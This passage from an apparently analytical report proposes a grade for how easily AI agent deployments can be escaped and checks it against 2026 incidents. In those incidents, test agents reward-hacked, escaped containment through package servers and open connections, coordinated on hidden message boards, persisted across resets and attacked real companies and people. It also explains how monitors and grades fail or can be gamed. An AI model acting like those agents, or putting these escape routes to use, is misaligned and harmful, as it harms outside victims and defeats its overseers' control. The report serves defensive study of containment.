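The totals happen to put these three in the same order as the grades, but the two orders can differ after repairs. Suppose the AI company limits the number of jobs each agent can start, has the cluster enforce the limit, and keeps a list of everything running. The research agent's persistence rating falls to 2 and its replication rating to 1, which gives it a total of 10, the same as the coding agent. But if the easiest remaining route requires an unknown flaw in an up-to-date server, the research agent is graded Guarded, while the coding agent is still Weak.

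### Barriers that fail together

The Layered grade is only as good as the claim that the barriers have no shared cause of failure. Suppose three barriers each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they are independent, they all fail together once in 1,000 times:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a single event that defeats all three, such as a mistake in a settings file that controls them all. The chance of losing every barrier becomes

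0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

This is about 51 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Cutting each barrier's own failure rate from 10 to 1 per cent would only lower the result to 5.0 per cent, and adding a fourth barrier that depends on the same settings file would help just as little. Reducing the chance of the shared mistake from 5 to 1 per cent, with the original barriers, would lower the result to 1.1 per cent.

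Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the shared fault. Each would appear to fail 14.5 per cent of the time, counting its own faults and the shared one. An assessor who multiplied those three rates would get 0.3 per cent, about 17 times too low. To find shared causes, the assessor has to ask what the barriers have in common, which might be a kernel, an administrator's account, an update service or the same tired person responsible for all of them.

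Engineers rarely have a good estimate of how likely a shared cause of failure is, and the 5 per cent is invented. The grade therefore counts barriers with a known shared cause as one, which may be too harsh if that cause is very unlikely. This seems a reasonable default because an operator who objects can separate the barriers or produce evidence that the cause is rare.

### A simulation of the whole chain

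Another way to combine the parts is to simulate them. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, September 2026) uses a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing uncertain inputs at random many times and counting how often an incident follows. An incident needs five things to happen in turn: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, gets past its containment, finds usable access, keeps that access long enough, and avoids detection until it has affected something outside.

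The probability of each stage is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of inputs between 0 and 1.

| Stage | z |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −3.0 + 1.7 × capability + 1.3 × reward pressure + 1.1 × task difficulty |
| Containment escape | −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness |
| Usable access | −2.5 + 1.7 × capability + 1.8 × credential weakness |
| Persistence | −2.4 + 1.4 × capability + 1.1 × monitoring weakness |
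| Detection failure | −1.4 + 2.3 × monitoring weakness + 1.2 × authorisation weakness |

Ozer and colleagues drew the inputs from Beta distributions, which are a convenient way to describe uncertain numbers between 0 and 1. Capability follows Beta(5,3), with an average of 0.63. Reward pressure and task difficulty follow Beta(4,3), with an average of 0.57. A weak control's strength follows Beta(2,5), which averages 0.29, and a strong control's follows Beta(7,2) or Beta(8,2), which average 0.78 and 0.80. Weakness is 1 minus strength. The researchers chose the distributions and weights by judgement, not from measurements of real systems.

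With average inputs and weak controls, the five probabilities are about 36, 53, 46, 32 and 75 per cent, and their product is 2.1 per cent. The first stage corresponds to an attempt, so leaving it out gives this model's version of escapability, about 5.9 per cent. The full simulation, with 100,000 runs for each set of controls, gave these results:

| Controls | Runs with an incident | Reduction from weak controls |
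|---|---|---|
| All weak | 2.498% | |
| Strong isolation only | 1.868% | 25% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.093% | 56% |
| All four strong | 0.301% | 88% |

Monitoring appears to do more good than isolation in this table largely because the researchers put monitoring in two of the five equations, once with the largest weight of any control, and put isolation in only one. The result is therefore not evidence about real agents. Capability has the strongest correlation with incidents for a similar reason, since it appears in four equations.

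The equations also can't represent a disconnected machine. Even when isolation weakness is zero, they give an agent of average capability a 29 per cent chance of getting past containment. That may be a fair guess for a well-configured firewall, but it makes no sense for a computer with no connection.

To check whether their conclusion depended on the exact weights, Ozer and colleagues randomly changed every number in the equations by up to 25 per cent, 300 times. Strong controls at every stage gave the lowest rate each time, and weak controls the highest. Changes of that size can't turn a positive weight negative, so stronger controls always reduce risk in the model, and the order was bound to stay the same apart from random noise. The size of the reduction, which ranged from 74 to 98 per cent, is more informative.

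Ozer and colleagues also compared their figures with an experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.137 per cent. They say their range is not obviously incompatible with this. But the comparison provides little support, because the rate for weak controls is about 18 times higher and tampering with a reward differs from breaking into another company.

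The most serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the simulation draws the strength of each control separately. In a real deployment, one misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together. A 1 per cent chance of a fault that defeated all four later stages would more than double the rate with strong controls, from 0.30 to about 0.66 per cent.

A simulation can show what a set of assumptions implies and which inputs are most worth measuring but, as Ozer and colleagues say clearly, it can't show how likely a particular deployment is to fail. The narrow intervals they report, such as 2.40 to 2.60 per cent for weak controls, reflect only the randomness of the simulation, so they would be just as narrow if every weight were wrong.

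An assessor could use simulation more modestly, to check whether the route that looks easiest really is. Suppose one route needs a single failure with a probability between 10 and 50 per cent, and a second needs two independent failures, each with a probability between 20 and 80 per cent. The midpoints give 30 per cent for the first route and 25 per cent for the second, so the first looks easier. But if every value in those ranges is equally likely, the second route is easier in about 37 per cent of draws. The assessor should report both routes, because an operator who repaired only the first could leave the easier one open.

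### Whether assessors would agree

A grade is not much use if two competent assessors give the same deployment different ones. Some disagreement seems certain, because Cihon and colleagues' raters agreed poorly on what actions an agent could take, and the trial grade relies on the same kind of judgement. Assessors will probably agree more often on facts, such as whether a key can rent machines, than on judgements, such as whether a flaw is "uncommon". A shared list of examples for each grade, updated as new test results appear, would help them agree on these judgements.

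Missing a route is a worse error than grading one slightly too harshly. Two assessors who work separately can estimate how many routes they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one finds a routes, the other finds b, and c routes are on both lists, the total number is roughly

N ≈ (a × b) / c

Suppose one assessor finds eight routes and the other finds six, with four in common. Together they have found ten, and the formula gives an estimated total of 12, so about two are still missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all routes are equally easy to find and that the assessors don't think alike, and neither is quite true. Both assessors are likely to miss an obscure route, particularly if they have the same training or use the same AI model to help.

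### Gaming the grade and publishing it

If customers or regulators rely on a grade, operators will have a reason to improve their grade without improving their controls. They might tighten the settings for inspection week and relax them afterwards. Assessors could guard against this by choosing which running deployments to inspect and by reading the settings history from the weeks before and after. They should also name the strongest model the deployment can call, because an operator could otherwise ask for a grade that assumes a weaker one.

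A subtler trick is to split one deployment into two. Suppose one agent holds a cloud key but has no network connection, and another has a connection but no key. Each might earn a good grade separately, but if they share a folder, the first can pass the key to the second, and the pair is Open. Assessors should therefore grade any agents that can exchange files or messages as a single deployment. An operator could also add a second barrier that depends on the same account as the first, just to earn a Layered grade. The operator should have to show that the barriers don't share a cause of failure. No agent should prepare the inventory for its own assessment.

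The grade could also discourage operators from looking for weaknesses. An operator who searches hard will find more routes around the controls and may get a worse grade than one who barely searched. Reporting the effort behind each grade, such as the number of assessors and the hours they spent, would reduce this problem, as would giving operators a fixed time to close a route before the grade becomes public.

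Publishing too much would help intruders, and possibly the agent. An agent that can read the company's documents might find its own assessment, and knowing the weakness could help it escape, as such knowledge helped Opus 4.5 in SandboxEscapeBench. A sensible compromise is to publish the grade, the assumed model, the date and the stopping time, and keep the description of each route where the agents can't read it. Whether to publish the five ratings is harder to decide, because customers would find them useful but an intruder could see from a 3 for credentials where to start. Large customers could see the details under a confidentiality agreement.

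### When a grade expires

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that people should think of containment more as a rule that the whole system must enforce continuously than as a place that encloses the agent. The rule must hold even when someone changes a setting and accidentally creates a way out. By that standard, a grade describes a deployment only on the day of the assessment, and some later changes should cancel it immediately.

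| Change | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|
| A stronger model, or longer runs than the assessor assumed | Void |
| A new tool, key, permitted service or link to another agent | Void until the assessor repeats the search for routes |
| A newly published flaw in one of the barriers | Void until the fix reaches the machine |
| An escape, or a serious alert that staff missed | Void |
| More of the company's work now depends on the agent | Repeat the shutdown drill and review the human dependence rating |
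| Fewer permissions, with everything else the same | Stands |

The last row lets operators tighten their controls without another assessment, which saves a lot of work. Software can also treat tightening and loosening differently. Takashita mentions Progent, a system that can narrow an agent's permissions by itself but needs approval to widen them. That approval could also trigger a new assessment.

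Grades need an expiry date as well, since operators won't notice every relevant change. Suppose such changes happen at random, on average once every two months. The chance that a grade is still valid after t months is

e^(−t/2)

This is 61 per cent after one month, 22 per cent after three and 0.25 per cent after a year. An annual certificate would be almost useless at that rate of change. Monthly assessments by people would be expensive, so a program would have to do most of the checking, repeating the search for routes whenever someone changes a setting.

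Automatic checks will find only the kinds of route they were built to detect. *Securing AI testing environments* advises organisations to use lessons from incidents and evaluations to improve later testing. Assessors could do the same by adding each newly discovered kind of route to a shared list and checking existing grades against it. A deployment might then lose its grade because of a route discovered at another company.

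## Checking the grade against the incidents of 2026

Several routes of this kind became public in the summer of 2026, when three organisations found that AI agents they were testing had attacked or tried to deceive real companies and people. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and AISI on 4 August. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and *The Indian Express* reported. We can use these incidents to check whether the trial grade would have been a useful warning, but a fair check can only use what the operators could have known at the time.

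### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to work alone, in containers with no direct internet connection, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

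Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and METR warns that it may not have caught all their errors. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage.

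The agents got free only as a means of passing their tests. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a cheated answer look honest. OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for ready-made solutions. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but METR understands that it made no such check, so they could have passed with an answer they had already worked out.

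The agents got out through an internal package server that OpenAI allowed their containers to fetch software from. The server had its own internet connection. On 26 May agents exploited a flaw in it to reach other addresses, and on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt it, they did so again through a different, previously unknown flaw. On 9 July one agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network rules blocked it, so it reached the internet through the package server instead.

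Some of OpenAI's other workloads could also use a web cache, a service for reading web pages under central controls. In May, agents used it to create a repository and a relay program on Hugging Face, so the service evidently also let them write to outside sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

Many of the agents held the same credential for the package server. It let them store files there, which was enough for the first message board. In June they exploited a previously unknown flaw to turn it into an administrator's credential. OpenAI stopped issuing the shared credential in early July, but once the agents were online they found others. On 10 July one agent discovered 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The agents used these and some flaws in Hugging Face's software to obtain the company's own credentials,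 which gave them access to its private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging. An inventory of OpenAI's credentials would not have included the 14 from the dataset, because they belonged to people outside OpenAI.

Messages and accounts outlasted the runs that created them. One agent with little budget left passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and far more budget, which later coordinated hundreds of others. Administrator accounts that agents created on 26 June lasted until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July. The rebuilt server started empty, yet agents had a new message board running on 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board and internet access were available, and found that training had rewarded similar tricks. Some of what survived the reset was therefore probably in the model's weights, which cleaning a server does not change.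 On 19 July, agents running on another model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI's report describes no agent copying a model's weights or setting up another agent elsewhere. The agents hardly needed to, because OpenAI had already started tens of thousands of them and those on the board could recruit the rest. They left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that carried out their commands, but the models issuing the commands were still running at OpenAI, so stopping those models would have stopped the attack. Something like this happened by accident at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, shut down at once for reasons METR could not establish, and activity then dropped sharply.

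People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Message board activity and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
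| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and staff found an unauthorised administrator account on it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, then resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The agents first reached the internet through the package server 54 days before OpenAI shut the tests down. Detection was only part of the problem, because the staff on duty on 27 June knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using the package server to send messages and move through the network. Stopping the test then would have ended it 22 days sooner, and two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the message board was in early July.

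The agents themselves gave no warning. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what the others were doing. It found between three and six, and none of them actually told a human.

### Anthropic's closed tests and AISI's open ones

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review found three incidents involving six runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs.

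An outside partner had built all the test environments. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so before it was taken down. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. These three incidents involved simple weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages with no login. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

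In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that its behaviour was reckless. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Under either explanation, the fault for an assessor of escapability to find was the open connection.

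AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The agents worked inside virtual machines, but AISI deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI's technical report says that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

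Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts a connection left open by mistake with one opened on purpose. An agent can escape by misusing access it was given, as well as by breaking out of its virtual machine. No agent broke out in AISI's case, and AISI says the case was not an escape, but it is borderline under this broader definition. Agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before an alert. One left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but needed help from GitHub, the code-sharing site, to remove what the agents had left there.

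### Grading the deployments beforehand

The table applies the trial grade to each set-up twice, first using what its operators knew or could easily have checked, and then with hindsight. The ratings are judgements based on the operators' own accounts, and another assessor might rate some set-ups a point higher or lower.

| Deployment | Network | Credentials | Persistence | Replication | Human dependence | Grade |
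|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early May | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Guarded |
| OpenAI, restart on 7 July | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Weak |
| OpenAI, with hindsight | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Weak |
| Anthropic, as described | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Guarded |
| Anthropic, as connected | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Open |
| AISI, before and after | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Open |

In early May, an ExploitGym agent at OpenAI would have needed an unknown flaw in the package server to escape, so the deployment grades as Guarded. Many operators would reasonably have accepted that grade for a test. The workloads with a web cache grade as Weak, because an agent needed only the access it was permitted and a credential that a stranger had left in public, a common mistake.

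By 7 July OpenAI had wiped the server, blocked the vulnerable functions and withdrawn the shared credential, so the five ratings add up to 5 instead of 7. The grade still gets worse, because OpenAI now knew that its agents could find unknown flaws in this server and take it over. The same agents had caused this failure a few days earlier, so it no longer counts as uncommon. Under the rule that a serious missed alert cancels a grade, OpenAI would also have needed a new assessment before the restart. The first of the new runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents had reached an outside website by shortly after midnight.

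Four of OpenAI's ratings rise with hindsight, but the July grade stays at Weak, so OpenAI already had the information it needed to assign that grade. The replication rating rises because on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster, where they could have started other programs. The staff who approved the restart had just dealt with a takeover of the server, so nobody can know whether a Weak grade would have persuaded anyone to delay it.

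Anthropic's grade depends on how the assessor worked. An assessor who read the description of the environment would have graded it Guarded, because it would take an uncommon mistake to connect it to the internet, but one who tried to open a web page from inside would have graded it Open within a minute. A grade based only on documents would have been worse than no grade here, because it would have given false reassurance.

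AISI's deployment was Open from the start, and its staff knew that the internet was available. They could only have learned from a grade that this access mattered more than it used to. AISI says that the risk had been acceptable with earlier models and that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. An expiry date that depends on the model would have forced AISI to revisit the decision sooner.

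The trial scale is also ambiguous about credentials. Neither Anthropic nor AISI reports giving its agents the accounts they misused online, which suggests a rating of 0. But an agent with open internet access can sign up for free accounts, as Mythos 5 did in both organisations' tests, and that ability counts as a 3, which is the rating used in the table. A better scale would list issued credentials separately from those an agent could create or find.

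An assessor could have found some of the weaknesses behind these incidents, but not all.

| Weakness | Could an assessor have found it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server connected to the outside | Yes, from a map of connections |
| Many OpenAI runs shared a credential that could store files | Yes, from an inventory |
| A host at OpenAI had a kernel flaw that was already public | Yes, from update records |
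| OpenAI's package server had unknown flaws | Only as a possibility |
| Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials | Only as a possibility |
| Anthropic's test environments were online by mistake | Yes, but only by testing the connection |
| AISI's agents had open internet access and no live monitoring | Yes, from the settings |

The unknown flaws matter most to the argument for grading, because they were essential to OpenAI's incident and no inspection could have listed them. An assessor could still have counted how many it would take to reach the internet, as in k-zero-day safety. One flaw in the package server was enough, so k was 1 in May and again in July.

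### Why the rates do not compare

The published figures look like measurements of one quantity, but they count different events and divide them by different totals.

| Source of the figure | What counts as a case | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A run with unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | Runs of one challenge, all with internet access | 10 in 122, or 8% |
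| Anthropic, first review | An incident of unauthorised access to real systems | Test runs in which Claude might have had internet access | 3 in 141,006, or about 2 in 100,000 |
| Anthropic, wider review | A run that was part of such an incident | Transcripts of many kinds, including training and non-cyber tests | 7 in about 481 million, or 1.5 in 100 million |
| METR, on OpenAI | An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | Agents launched for the tests | About 700 in tens of thousands |

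AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times the one from Anthropic's first review, but the two rates are based on different kinds of runs. Every AISI run had a working internet connection. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were ones where Claude might have had a connection, and most may not have had one. If, for illustration, only 100 of them did, the six runs in which Claude attacked real systems would be 6 per cent of the runs where it could have, which is close to AISI's figure. The gap between the rates therefore doesn't show that AISI's set-up was 4,000 times easier to escape, or that its agents were that much more inclined to misbehave.

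The rate can be almost anything, depending on what the total includes. If we count runs instead of incidents, Anthropic's first review gives a rate of about 4 in 100,000. The wider review counts one more run, but its rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts of other kinds. That search was a sensible way to look for missed incidents, and it found no others of similar or worse severity, but it was not designed to estimate how often an agent attacks something when it has the opportunity.

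The figures are easier to interpret if we separate the chance that an agent attempts an escape from the chance that the attempt succeeds. In AISI's tests there was no barrier between the agents and the internet, so an attempt was almost certain to succeed, and the 8 per cent mostly measures how often agents tried something they shouldn't. In Anthropic's tests an attempt was almost certain to succeed wherever the connection was open, and presumably far less likely to succeed elsewhere. In OpenAI's tests the agents had to get through a real barrier, but once a few had done it, they told the others how.

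AISI's 8 per cent is also imprecise. If the 122 runs had been independent, 10 cases would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 14 per cent. But some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left, so the real uncertainty is larger. The rate also varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine cases in 43 runs, or 21 per cent, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in 44 for the other five models. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the same rate would have produced about 26 cases in 122 runs.

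The agents in OpenAI's case did not act independently. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, then between 1 and 4 per cent of them joined the attack. But METR found that more than 90 per cent joined among the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. An agent's chance of taking part depended mostly on whether it had found the board. This fits Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads between agents.

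### Tests with the safeguards off

All the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI counted came from cybersecurity tests. The operators had told the agents to break into something and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Neither is true of a customer's office assistant, so none of these rates applies to it.

The missing safeguards probably made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside an ExploitGym task more than a hundredfold. Anthropic reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both companies tested their safeguards after they knew what to look for, which tends to make safeguards look more effective than they are.

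Difficult or impossible tasks were also common in the incidents. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) were tasks that no model had solved, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that led them to believe there was no legitimate solution, and one of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude could not reach its intended target. AISI notes that this doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

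Ordinary work also includes tasks that can't be done as asked, and the evidence from outside cybersecurity is less comforting for those tasks. OpenAI traces the first attempt to get online through the package server to 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. The first message on the board came four days later from an agent that was missing a file of protein data, and neither agent had been asked to hack anything.

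There is also a selection effect in the other direction, because people know only about incidents that somebody noticed. AISI's alert went off because an agent used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted a search and the transcripts still existed. The oldest case had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A company that keeps no detailed records of its agents could not have done the same search, so its lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that it had none.

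### What the operators changed

OpenAI made the most extensive changes. On 20 July it required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. It later removed the package server from that environment. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to connect to the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored web content when a task needs it. They run behind two layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the cluster. If the two layers share no cause of failure, this could raise the grade from Weak to Layered.

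The new rules for responding to alerts may matter just as much. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. Staff on call for a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically when nobody responds. In July, agents were back on the internet for more than 11 days before anyone began to stop them. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would not have been enough without the rule about pausing, because people saw an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

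These changes did not remove every route, as the misconfigured DNS server showed in September.

AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cybersecurity tests, and staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. If the controls limit agents to a short list of services, the network rating falls from 3 to 2. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and is checking that each task has a legitimate solution. Checking for a solution makes an escape attempt less likely but doesn't make the deployment harder to escape.

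Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It has since strengthened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Its new pre-release tests include a deliberately misconfigured challenge that cannot be solved within the rules. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Even at 30 per cent, an operator still has to rely on the environment to stop the model.

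Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. An assessor should not count that monitor as a second barrier behind the model's own judgement, since the same mistaken belief caused both to fail.
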